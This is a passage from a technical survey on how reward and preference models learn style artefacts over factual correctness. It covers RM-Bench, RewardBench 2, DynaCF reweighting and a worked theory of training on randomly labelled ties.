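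A preference model can't learn factual fidelity from LAMP, because the dataset's paragraphs have no source to check them against and none of its seven edit categories covers factual errors. By the researchers' rough measure, 70% of the edits other than deletions preserved the meaning. Training for fidelity would require experts to correct a draft's content without changing its style, or at least to mark the two kinds of edit separately. A developer could then apply only the content corrections and get pairs that differ in little else.

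The main drawback is that experts have to do new work, since the texts they have already written can't serve as edited drafts. The LAMP writers received $100 for each batch of 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours, and the project lasted two and a half months. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would cost $40,000 and take 1,200 hours, and physicians would charge much more. Editors also disagree about what needs changing. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made about six.

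## Tests that cross correctness with style

A preference model can pass a test on held-out pairs just by recognising the artefacts that those pairs share with its training pairs. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, express the problem as

$$P_{\text{new}}\big[r(x,y_w)>r(x,y_l)\big]\ll P_{\text{train}}\big[r(x,y_w)>r(x,y_l)\big].$$

$P_{\text{train}}$ is the model's accuracy on pairs like those in training. $P_{\text{new}}$ is its accuracy on pairs that differ in quality in the same way, but whose spurious features no longer predict the label. To measure $P_{\text{new}}$, a developer needs pairs in which the wrong text has the style that usually accompanies the correct text.

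### The RM-Bench grid

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built such pairs for chat, mathematics, code and safety. The chat part is the most relevant here because its wrong answers contain inserted factual errors. They made it as follows:

1. They kept 519 factual questions from AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o answered each one.
2. GPT-4o then put an error into each answer. The prompt included 23 worked examples of corrupted sentences, to overcome the model's reluctance to write false statements.
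3. Annotators checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered one really contained an error. Only 183 questions passed.
4. GPT-4o's answers were detailed and formatted with headings and bold type. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a second version of each, and summarised that to make a short third version.

Each question therefore has three correct answers and three wrong ones, which gives nine comparisons. In one published example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says quantum entanglement. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the short correct answer 4.48, the short wrong answer 4.47 and a longer wrong answer 4.66. The grid below also uses three invented scores, 4.70 for the detailed correct answer, 4.85 for the formatted correct answer and 4.80 for the formatted wrong one. Each cell shows the correct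 answer's score minus the wrong answer's.

| Correct answer | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | +0.01 | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Detailed | +0.23 | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| Formatted | +0.38 | +0.19 | +0.05 |

On the diagonal, both answers have the same style, and the share of positive cells is the Normal accuracy, here 100%. Below the diagonal, the correct answer has the richer style, and the share is the Easy accuracy, also 100%. Above the diagonal, the wrong answer has the richer style, and the share is the Hard accuracy, here 0%. This model picks the wrong answer whenever that answer is longer or better formatted, which is not apparent from its 67% average over the nine cells.

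A model that always chose the richer style, regardless of correctness, would score 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. If style had no effect on a model's choices, its accuracy would be the same on all three. Normal accuracy therefore measures how well a model distinguishes true from false when style is held roughly constant, and the gap between Easy and Hard measures how much style affects its choices. The table shows chat results from 2024, in percent.

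| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 86.2 | 75.4 | 52.1 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.6 | 54.3 | 12.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 72.9 | 82.7 | 80.3 |
| SteerLM-70B | 41.4 | 60.5 | 68.9 |

The first model had the best average over all four parts of the benchmark. Liu, Yao and colleagues correctly stress that such models do worse than guessing on Hard, but this result is easy to misread as a failure to detect errors. The model could detect the errors, since it ranked 80% of the pairs correctly when the styles matched. But when the wrong answer had the richer style, the model's preference for that style outweighed the error in almost half of the comparisons. The Tülu model's results are close to those of a model that ranks answers by style alone.

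SteerLM-70B scores well on Hard because it prefers short, plain answers, and the wrong answer there is the more elaborate one. It does badly when the correct answer is more elaborate. A developer who reported only Hard accuracy would mistake this bias against elaborate answers for robustness.

The styles on the diagonal do not match perfectly either. In chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a preference for length lowers Normal accuracy too. A developer with expert text can avoid this by writing the style versions first and inserting the error afterwards. For the discharge summary about apixaban, the developer would take the original shorthand, a paraphrase and a round-trip translation, then change "5 mg" to "2.5 mg" in a copy of each. The pairs on the diagonal would then differ only in the dose. The most informative cell would compare the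 right dose in translated wording with the wrong dose in a physician's own shorthand. Unlike RM-Bench's chat questions, the grid could also include the patient's record and so test fidelity to a source.

The grid also works for DPO models, as long as the developer keeps the reference model. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared DPO models with separate reward models trained on the same four data sets. The DPO models averaged 57.5% to 62.1%, and the reward models averaged 52.2% to 60.1%. Without the reference model's probabilities, the DPO models fell to between 44.6% and 54.4%. One likely reason is that a text's raw log-probability falls with every added word, which favours short answers.

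### Scores since 2024

In 2024 the best average over all four parts was 70.1%, with 46.6% on Hard. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) raised the average to 82.6% in *Skywork-Reward-V2* with an 8-billion-parameter model, which scores 91.9% on Easy, 85.7% on Normal and 70.1% on Hard. They used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss but changed the data, selecting 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. People labelled a small part of the data and had to use a search engine whenever a label depended on facts. Among the models they list that reason in words before judging, the best averages 83.9%.

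RM-Bench was still a standard test in September 2026, when *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) used it alongside RewardBench 2. Models trained on older data still tend to prefer rich style to correctness. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trained on the 2024 Skywork pairs scored 42.4% on Hard. A debiasing method raised that to 52.6%, but Easy fell from 87.6% to 82.0% and Normal rose only from 70.6% to 71.2%. The method weakened the model's preference for rich style but hardly improved its recognition of errors.

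Small differences between scores reported in different papers mean little. For example, InternLM2-20B, an older reward model, scored 50.7% on Hard in the original RM-Bench results but 62.8% in the comparison that *Patterning in Practice* reproduces.

### Wrong answers in RewardBench 2

All the wrong chat answers in RM-Bench contain inserted errors, and the experiments on news summaries showed that skill at spotting inserted errors may not transfer to real ones. The factuality part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of error. Language models answered real users' questions, sometimes normally and sometimes with instructions to make subtle factual errors. Two other language models then judged each answer, and Malik and colleagues labelled it accurate or inaccurate only if both judges agreed. They also spot-checked the labels. Each of the 475 items has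 one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing scores 25%.

This filter probably discards many of the subtlest errors, because the two judges are likely to disagree on them. An answer counts as correct if both judges miss its error. The benchmark also does not match the four answers in style, so its factuality score, unlike the RM-Bench grid, cannot separate knowledge from style.

The benchmark is still useful for comparing training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The reward models scored 60% to 63% on factuality when trained on the Skywork pairs, the source of most of F-DPO's data, and 69% to 75% when trained on a larger set of pairs labelled by GPT-4o. On the part of the benchmark that tests whether an answer stays on topic, the Skywork pairs gave the better result for all five starting models. A reward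 model can therefore have a high average over several skills and still judge factuality poorly.

Another part of RewardBench 2 tests ties, where several answers are equally correct. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer. It earns further credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model might give the original apixaban sentence 2.1, its paraphrase 1.4 and the version with the wrong dose 1.2. Both correct versions rank above the wrong one, but the paraphrase scores 0.7 points below the original, while the wrong dose scores only 0.2 below the paraphrase. Training a language model on these scores would reward copying the original's shorthand far more than getting the dose right.

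RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's ability to pick the best answer better than its usefulness in reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the average score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 answers, and factuality was the part of the benchmark that correlated most strongly. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, the scores were useful only for identifying the weak ones. Several high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different starting model than the model being trained.

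A developer can also use a reward to score the outputs of several trained models and compare the resulting ranking with independent tests of factuality. Amatya and colleagues did this for the rewards behind the five factuality-tuning methods they rebuilt. FLAME's reward ranked the untuned model's answers above the FLAME-tuned model's. Another method's reward rose as answers added filler claims, and a third method's reward favored shorter answers. A reward designed for factuality can evidently still measure style.

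### Five biases and their source

RM-Bench varies only length and formatting. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features that language models tend to overuse:

- **Length:** the answer adds words without adding information.
- **Structure:** it uses a list where prose would do.
- **Jargon:** it uses technical terms that the reader does not need.
- **Sycophancy:** it flatters the user or agrees too readily.
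- **Vagueness:** it makes many general claims and few specific ones.

For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote one answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove it. Three people compared each pair of rewrites, and the majority judgment was used. Comparing the exaggerated version with the original answer would have mixed the effect of the feature with other effects of GPT-4o's rewriting.

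The four reward models tested, all trained on Skywork data, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, compared with about 50% for random choice. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness, so the models did worse than chance there. For structure, the models chose the list 89.5% of the time, but disagreement was only about 15% because people usually preferred the list too. A strong preference for a style is a fault only if the reader does not share it. The judges were mostly members of the public, and a cardiologist might well want more jargon than they did.

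Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the cause in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. A slight imbalance in the labels seems to have become a much stronger preference in the models. The evidence is only correlational, since all four models had the same training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues also treat the Skywork labels as human preferences, but an existing reward model assigned most of them, and its biases may have carried over into the labels.

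To correct this, they took training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o exaggerate it in the rejected answer, and left the chosen answer unchanged. After further training on these pairs and some ordinary ones, the models' conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Conflict fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not favoured sycophancy more than people did before this training, so teaching them to avoid it overcorrected.

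In the repair's new pairs, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answer, so a model can lower its loss by learning to penalise GPT-4o's rewriting, a weakness found throughout this subject. The test pairs partly guard against this because GPT-4o rewrote both texts. But GPT-4o also exaggerated the features in the test pairs, so the repaired models may have learned to recognise vagueness only as GPT-4o writes it. Testing them on answers exaggerated by people or another model would settle the question.

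### Checks on the pairs themselves

A developer can look for artefacts before training. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran two such checks on 2,830 pairs of answers to personal questions. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen answer that covers the points a particular user cares about and a rejected answer that avoids them.

First, Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to tell chosen from rejected answers by style alone. One used only how often an answer contained each of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five measurements: number of tokens, number of sentences, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and density of punctuation. Neither exceeded 65% accuracy in any of the three subject areas, and they conclude that style does not reliably identify the chosen answer.

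Style carries some information about the label, since the style classifiers averaged about 64% and guessing would score 50%. Six existing reward models scored between 59.5% and 68.0% on the same pairs, and three of them scored below the classifiers' average. A preference model also has an easier task, because it can compare two texts, while the classifiers apparently saw one at a time. If a classifier's scores followed bell curves of equal width, 65% on single texts would correspond to about 71% on pairs. A preference model trained on these pairs could therefore match most of the existing ones by learning only style, and nothing about what users wanted.

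In the second check, the language model Qwen2.5-32B paraphrased every answer, and the six reward models scored the pairs again. Their accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so they evidently did not depend on the exact wording. But they had never trained on the pairs, so they could not have learned the artefacts specific to them. To find out what a model learns from the pairs, a developer would need to train one on them and then test it on held-out pairs before and after paraphrasing.

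Ma and colleagues also report that the chosen and rejected answers shared fewer words after paraphrasing, and they take this as a sign that paraphrasing had erased the traces of the original prompts. But less overlap shows only that the two answers had become less alike. Rerunning the style classifiers on the paraphrases would have tested the claim directly.

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
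|---|---|---|
| Style classifier scores about 50% | Simple cues in the features it was given | Cues in other features, such as how much detail a text includes |
| Style classifier scores near 100% | Nothing | The model may use the style cue, the facts or both |
| Accuracy holds after both texts are paraphrased | Reliance on wording that the paraphrase changed | Reliance on length, order or choice of details, which survive paraphrase |
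| Accuracy falls after both texts are paraphrased | Full robustness to rewording | The model may rely on wording, or the paraphrase may have changed a fact |

The third row needs particular caution when the negatives are machine-written. Sun and colleagues found that paraphrasing does little to hide which chatbot wrote an answer, so a preference model may still be able to tell where a paraphrased negative came from. Hiding the source document from the classifier, as Utama and colleagues did with news articles, catches some of what these checks miss, because the classifier sees all of the text being judged and not just a list of style features.

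### Measuring sensitivity during training

The tests so far find a problem before or after training. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the reward model's sensitivity to style during training and gives less weight to the pairs that seem to be teaching it to rely on style.

For each training pair they use simple rules to make altered copies of the chosen text, with different formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases but the same content. The rejected text stays as it is. Let $m_i$ be the model's current score for the chosen text of pair $i$ minus its score for the rejected one, and let $m_{i,k}$ be the same difference when altered copy $k$ replaces the chosen text. With $K_i$ copies, the sensitivity is

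$$s_i=\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}|m_i-m_{i,k}|+\mu\,\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\mathbb{I}[m_{i,k}<0].$$

The first term is the average change in the difference. The second is a penalty $\mu$ times the share of copies that now score below the rejected text. The pair's ordinary Bradley–Terry loss then gets the weight $w_i=\max(0.1,\,1-s_i)$.

Suppose the chosen text leads by 0.8. Removing its bold type alone reduces the lead to 0.6, and removing a stock opening phrase alone puts it 0.1 behind. The changes of 0.2 and 0.9 average 0.55, and one of the two edited copies loses. If $\mu=0.5$, the sensitivity is $0.55+0.25=0.80$ and the pair counts for a fifth of its normal weight.

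Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with and without this weighting and tested them on RM-Bench.

| Model and training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary loss | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary loss | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 72.1 |

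Accuracy rose on Normal as well as Hard, so the models seem to have become both better at recognising errors and less influenced by style. Much of that influence remains, since the smaller model's Easy and Hard scores are still 41 points apart. The smaller model's overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 63.5% to 66.1%, but the larger model's rose by only 0.1 points.

Measuring the sensitivities helped only when the researchers repeated it during training, and more frequent updates helped more. The smaller model's Hard score was 38.5% when they computed the sensitivities once before training and 40.2% when they computed them once after a short warm-up, compared with 41.3% for ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so its sensitivity to a change of style does little to predict which pairs will later encourage them.

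DynaCF would need changes before it could help with altered expert text. It alters only the chosen text, as Liu, Miao and colleagues acknowledge, but in manufactured pairs the artefact is usually in the rejected text. Rewording a physician's "f/u" would not change the "cardiological control" in 10,000 translated negatives. The weighting also relies on differences between pairs. If every pair has the same artefact to the same degree, every weight falls by about the same amount, and the model still learns the artefact, but more slowly.

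## Why preference training picks up artefacts, and how ties reduce this

A model won't necessarily learn an artefact, even when every pair shares it. If most of the rejected texts also contain false content, the model could lower its loss by learning to recognise that instead. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) worked out how much training makes a model rely on each. To reduce its reliance on the artefact, they add pairs of equally good texts with random labels.

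### From the first step to the optimum

The analysis splits a text's features into core ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, and treats the text's score as their weighted sum. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the list of changes that training has made to the weights, and let $\Delta\phi$ be the chosen text's features minus the rejected text's. The chosen text then leads by the margin

$$z=\beta\,\tilde\theta^{\top}\Delta\phi,$$

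and the DPO loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$. A separate reward model is the special case with $\beta=1$ and starting weights of zero, so the result covers both kinds of preference model. It follows in four steps:

1. Each pair pushes the weights in the direction $\Delta\phi$, with strength $\beta(1-\sigma(z))$. The push weakens as the margin grows.
2. Before training, every margin is zero and every push has strength $\beta/2$. The first step therefore moves the weights along $\mu$, the average of $\Delta\phi$ over all pairs. Any spurious feature that is more common in the chosen texts gains weight immediately.
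3. While the margins are small, $1-\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12-\tfrac z4$. The average push is then about $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu-\tfrac{\beta^2}{4}\Sigma\tilde\theta$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$, a table of how the feature differences vary together.
4. Training stops changing the weights when the average push is zero, which gives

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta^{\star}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

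Under the approximation, a pair contributes no gradient when its margin is 2. The optimum in the last equation is therefore an ordinary least-squares fit with a target margin of 2 for every pair, and it uses whichever features bring the margins closest to that target.

The derivation assumes that training only reweights fixed features, that changing a spurious feature never changes which text people prefer, and that the margins stay small. It also assumes that no feature difference is an exact combination of the others. The first assumption holds only roughly for a language model, since training can also change how the model represents a text.

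### An artefact in every pair

Suppose an expert wrote every chosen text and a model produced every rejected one by editing it. The model's wording is the artefact, so the spurious difference is always 1. The edit broke a fact in 60% of the pairs, so the core difference is 1 in those and 0 in the rest. (For comparison, 54% of GPT-4's individual edits to clinical summaries did the intended damage.) The averages are

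$$\mu=\begin{bmatrix}0.6\\1\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{bmatrix}0.6&0.6\\0.6&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

With $\theta_c$ as the weight on facts and $\theta_s$ as the weight on the artefact, the optimum solves

$$0.6\,\theta_c+0.6\,\theta_s=\frac{1.2}{\beta},\qquad 0.6\,\theta_c+\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $0.4\,\theta_s=0.8/\beta$, so $\theta_s=2/\beta$ and $\theta_c=0$. The artefact gets all the weight, although the edits broke a fact in most pairs. In the least-squares reading, this happens because the artefact alone gives every pair a margin of exactly 2, so giving weight to the facts would not improve the fit.

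The approximation is not accurate at these values. Its error is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 but can reach 0.12 at a margin of 2, where every pair in this example ends up. The exact loss has no finite optimum here, because the model can always lower it by raising the artefact's weight. Under ordinary gradient descent from zero, the weight on facts is about $1/\beta$ when the artefact's weight reaches $2/\beta$, and about $2.5/\beta$ when the artefact's weight reaches $10/\beta$. The model therefore gives the facts some weight, but always less than it gives the artefact. Given the right dose in machine wording and the wrong dose in a physician's wording, such a model picks the wrong dose at every stage of training.

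If the edit broke a fact in every pair, the two features would be indistinguishable and the equations would have no unique solution. Gradient descent would split the weight equally between the features, and the model would give those two texts the same score.

### Mean bias and leakage

With one core and one spurious feature, the general formula from Moya and colleagues reduces to

$$\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2},$$

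where the subscripts pick out entries of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. The first term in the numerator is mean bias, which is present whenever the chosen texts have more or less of the spurious feature on average. The second is correlation leakage, which is present when the spurious difference varies together with the core difference. In the 60% example, mean bias contributes $5/\beta$ and leakage $-3/\beta$. The spurious weight is zero only if the two terms happen to cancel or are both absent.

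Leakage matters for anyone who tries to remove an artefact by balancing it. Suppose half of the rejected texts omit a vital detail, which makes them one line shorter than the original and counts as an error of size 2. The other half add a minor false detail, which makes them one line longer and counts as an error of size 1. Chosen and rejected texts now have the same average length, so there is no mean bias. But the core and length differences are $(2,+1)$ in half the pairs and $(1,-1)$ in the other half, and the optimum is

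$$\theta_c=\frac{4}{3\beta},\qquad \theta_s=-\frac{2}{3\beta}.$$

These weights give both kinds of pair a margin of 2. The model has learned to penalise length because doing so evens out the large margins from serious errors and the small margins from minor ones. Mixing additions with omissions removes the obvious length cue, but a developer would also have to ensure that the change in length doesn't depend on how serious the error is.

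### Why more pairs of the same kind don't help

Both channels depend only on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which are properties of the process that makes the pairs. A larger sample gives more precise estimates of them, which brings the model closer to the same flawed optimum. If the translated letters always say "cardiological control", the model learns the same thing from a million of them as from 10,000.

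Moya and colleagues split a model's loss on new data into estimation error and shift error. Estimation error comes from the finite sample and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Shift error comes from the difference between the training data and the data in use, and it stays the same however large the sample is. Their experiments show both errors. When they trained a small neural network on 2,000 to 128,000 pairs and tested it on pairs whose spurious features pointed to the wrong response, its accuracy was about 25% at every training size.

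Relying on an artefact does harm only when the artefact stops predicting quality. This is likely when a developer uses the preference model to train a language model, because that language model won't keep writing like the one that produced the negative examples.

### What randomly labelled ties do

Moya and colleagues add the randomly labelled ties to the ordinary training data and leave the loss function unchanged. A model that favours one side of a tie by a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.13 when the label agrees and 2.13 when it doesn't, which averages 1.13. A model with a margin of zero has a loss of 0.69 either way. Training on ties therefore pushes the margin towards zero, and since both sides of a tie have equal core features, only changes to the weights on spurious features can reduce it.

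In the 60% example, suppose ties replace half of the data. Their core difference is 0 and their spurious difference is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so they add nothing to $\mu$ and only add to the spurious entry of $\Sigma$:

$$\mu=\begin{bmatrix}0.3\\0.5\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{bmatrix}0.3&0.3\\0.3&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The equations become $0.3\,\theta_c+0.3\,\theta_s=0.6/\beta$ and $0.3\,\theta_c+\theta_s=1/\beta$. Subtracting the first from the second gives $0.7\,\theta_s=0.4/\beta$, so the artefact's weight falls from $2/\beta$ to about $0.57/\beta$ and the weight on facts rises from 0 to about $1.43/\beta$. These values are also approximate, because the pairs with a broken fact still have a margin of 2. Under the exact loss, the artefact's weight settles at $0.59/\beta$, while the weight on facts keeps growing as long as training continues.

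The table gives the linearized weights, in units of $1/\beta$, for different shares of ties and two levels of editing quality.

| Share of ties | 60% of edits break a fact: artefact | Facts | 90% of edits break a fact: artefact | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 1.57 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 1.54 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 1.43 | 0.18 | 1.82 |

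Better editing makes no difference to the approximate optimum when there are no ties. With 10% ties, whether the facts or the artefact carry more weight depends on how good the editing is. The remaining artefact weight comes from edits that introduced no factual errors, because the expert's wording is still labelled as better in those pairs.

The pairs with harmless edits are ties that have been labelled as preferences. If a developer could identify these pairs, which make up 40% of the data, and randomise their labels, training on the same texts would give the facts a weight of $2/\beta$ and the artefact a weight of 0. Checking the existing edits may therefore be more useful than producing new pairs.

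### Paraphrases as ties

A faithful paraphrase of an expert's text is useless as a negative example for fidelity, but the two texts make a good tie. Randomly labelling either the note about apixaban or its paraphrase as preferred teaches a model to give less weight to the difference between "BID" and "twice daily".

A tie reduces the model's reliance only on features that differ between its two texts, so the paraphrases used in ties should come from the same model and procedure as the negatives. For the letters whose dose was changed and that were translated into Italian and back, the tie should pair an original letter with a round-trip translation that keeps the correct dose. This translation contains "cardiological control", as the negatives do, and the original does not, but neither text has false content. A tie that uses another model's paraphrase might leave that phrase's weight unchanged.

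Some paraphrases will lose a fact. Random labels prevent such a pair from teaching the model that the false version is better on average, but they do teach it to ignore the lost fact. Moya and colleagues tested near-ties with small core differences and large spurious ones. Reliance on the spurious features still fell sharply, and the core weights moved towards the values they would have had without any spurious features. However, the core differences in that test were independent of the spurious ones, whereas when a paraphrase loses a fact, the damage is always in the machine-worded version.

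If we extend the example to this case, the exact loss is lowest when, for each kind of pair, the model's probability that the original wins equals the share of labels that favour the original. The log-odds for pairs with no lost fact give the artefact's weight, and the extra log-odds for pairs with a lost fact give the weight on facts. The table assumes half ties and the earlier 60% of damaging edits, with weights again in units of $1/\beta$.

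| Paraphrases that lose a fact | Labels favouring the original, no fact lost | Labels favouring the original, fact lost | Artefact | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 100% | 0.59 | No limit |
| 10% | 65% | 93% | 0.64 | 1.93 |
| 25% | 67% | 85% | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 33% | 69% | 82% | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The method still works when a fair number of paraphrases lose a fact, but once about a third of all paraphrases do, the artefact outweighs the facts again. That threshold applies only to this example. Moya and colleagues say it is an open question how much mismatch a tie can have in general.

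### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested ties on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with an invented task. The model reads descriptions of two hotels and picks the better one for a traveller. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determine the right answer. Seven other details, such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, have no effect. In the 5,000 training pairs, the better hotel almost always has the more attractive values for these details too.

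The researchers trained the model using DPO, both with and without ties, then tested it with the correlation intact, removed and reversed. Ties made up 30% of the data. In the informative ties, the two hotels were nearly equal in quality but at opposite extremes on the seven details. In the uninformative ties, the details followed quality, so they hardly differed between the two hotels.

| Training | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
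|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64% to 87% without reducing accuracy on the original task. The ties were added to the full training set, but the extra data is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because informative ties helped much more than the same number of uninformative ones. In a separate series of runs, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose by 11 points when ties made up 10% of the data, half the gain when they made up 50%.

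The column for the removed correlation is harder to interpret. A model with some leftover preference for attractive details should do better when the correlation is absent than when it is reversed, but the model trained on informative ties did worse. The 74.0% figure without ties also can't be right as printed, because it is lower than the accuracy for either answer (74.5% when the first hotel was better, 77.8% when the second was).

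The setting is very artificial. A program wrote the descriptions from templates, and the researchers knew all seven spurious details and could push each one to its extreme in a tie. Someone paraphrasing discharge letters can't list every difference between a model's wording and a physician's, let alone maximise each one. Moya and colleagues name tests on natural preference data as the next step.

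### Objections to tie training

Tie training adds data in which the misleading correlation is weaker. A developer who knew about the artefact could presumably fix the data directly, but ties don't require anyone to identify it. Training on varied paraphrases as ties reduces the model's reliance on every feature in which they happen to differ, including features no one has noticed.

Someone still has to judge that the two texts in a tie are equally good. If that judge mistakes fluency for accuracy, the texts may only seem equally faithful, and training on them can't make the model better than the judge at assessing fidelity. It can still make the model rely less on cues that don't fool the judge. A physician who compares a paraphrase with the record line by line will be fooled by fewer cues than a hurried reader, so a small set of carefully checked ties could correct a model trained on quickly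 judged pairs. Ties are easier to check in altered expert text than in open-ended chat, because the checker has a source and only needs to find what changed.

A third objection is that a developer could use pairs in which the better text has the artefact, such as the right dose in translated wording chosen over the wrong dose in shorthand. Such a pair directly counters the bias against the artefact, so each one reduces the bias more than a tie does. But this works only for artefacts that the developer can name and insert, and with enough of these pairs the model would start to favour translated wording, an overcorrection like the one in Bharadwaj and colleagues' repair. Adding more ties doesn't cause this overcorrection, because the loss on ties is lowest when the spurious weight is zero.

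### Choosing which ties to use

Checking paraphrases costs time, so it would help to know which ones matter most. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues calculated how much each tie changes a model's reliance on spurious features. If $d$ is the spurious difference between the two texts and $m$ is the margin by which the trained model favours one of them, the average push from the tie, taken over both possible labels, has the size

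$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{|m|}{2}\Big)\,\lVert d\rVert .$$

A tie has no effect if the model already scores both options equally. The full calculation also accounts for how the other weights adjust, and it shows that some ties increase the model's reliance on artefacts. In tests on models that fit the theory, the calculation correctly predicted whether a tie would help or harm in 99.8% of cases.

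That calculation takes a lot of compute for a language model, so the researchers also tried a simpler rule. They train the model on the ordinary pairs, compute its margin on every candidate tie and keep the ties with the largest margins, regardless of which text scores higher. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. They make the candidates by altering only the spurious features of chosen texts, just as a developer would paraphrase an expert's text.

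They tested this on a revised hotel task and on real answers from a safety data set, to which they had added blue diamond emojis. The safe answer was always the better one, and in training it usually had more emojis. Each tie paired a safe answer with a copy that had no emojis. The table shows accuracy after training with 500 ties, on test data with the correlation reversed.

| Choice of ties | Hotels | Emojis |
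|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest margin | 92.1% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones, as did 500 selected ties on emojis. The advantage of selection shrank as the number of ties approached the full pool, because every method then uses the same ties. The simple rule did about as well as the compute-intensive calculation on hotels and better on emojis.

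Accuracy under a reversed correlation can also rise because the model has learned the opposite shortcut, such as penalising emojis. Moya and colleagues therefore also tested models on pairs in which the spurious features carried no information. Training on selected ties still beat training on random ones in this test, at least for the smaller models without text.

With paraphrased expert text, the simple rule may select pairs where the model strongly prefers the original because the paraphrase has lost a fact. This risk could not appear in either task, because removing an emoji never changes a fact. In the 60% example, with the artefact's weight at $2/\beta$ and the weight on facts at about $1/\beta$, a faithful paraphrase has a margin of 2 and an unfaithful one a margin of 3. The rule would select the unfaithful one first and train the model to ignore the error it had detected. A developer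 should therefore check the selected paraphrases against the source before using them, which is practical if there are only a few hundred.

### Neutral pairs in RRM

An earlier method, RRM (robust reward model training, 2025), also adds neutral pairs, but uses them to train a separate reward model. According to Moya and colleagues, RRM differs in giving each neutral pair a soft label, which assigns half of the preference to each text, and in creating its extra pairs without targeting any particular feature.

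The soft label matters less than it may seem. The loss on a neutral pair with a half-and-half label is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(z)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-z),$$

which is exactly the average loss on a tie with a random label. Random labels add some noise, but they work with software that accepts only chosen and rejected texts.

How the pairs are made matters more. Moya and colleagues suggest that a developer who doesn't know the spurious features could build ties from texts written for other prompts. For a patient's record, these might be a physician's letter and a machine-written letter, both about a different patient. Neither is faithful to the record, so they are roughly tied, and they differ in many stylistic features. Such pairs need no paraphrase and hardly any checking. But *Selective Tie Learning* points out that RRM keeps many extra pairs even after filtering, so training takes more compute.

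### SFT, DPO and KTO on the same artefacts

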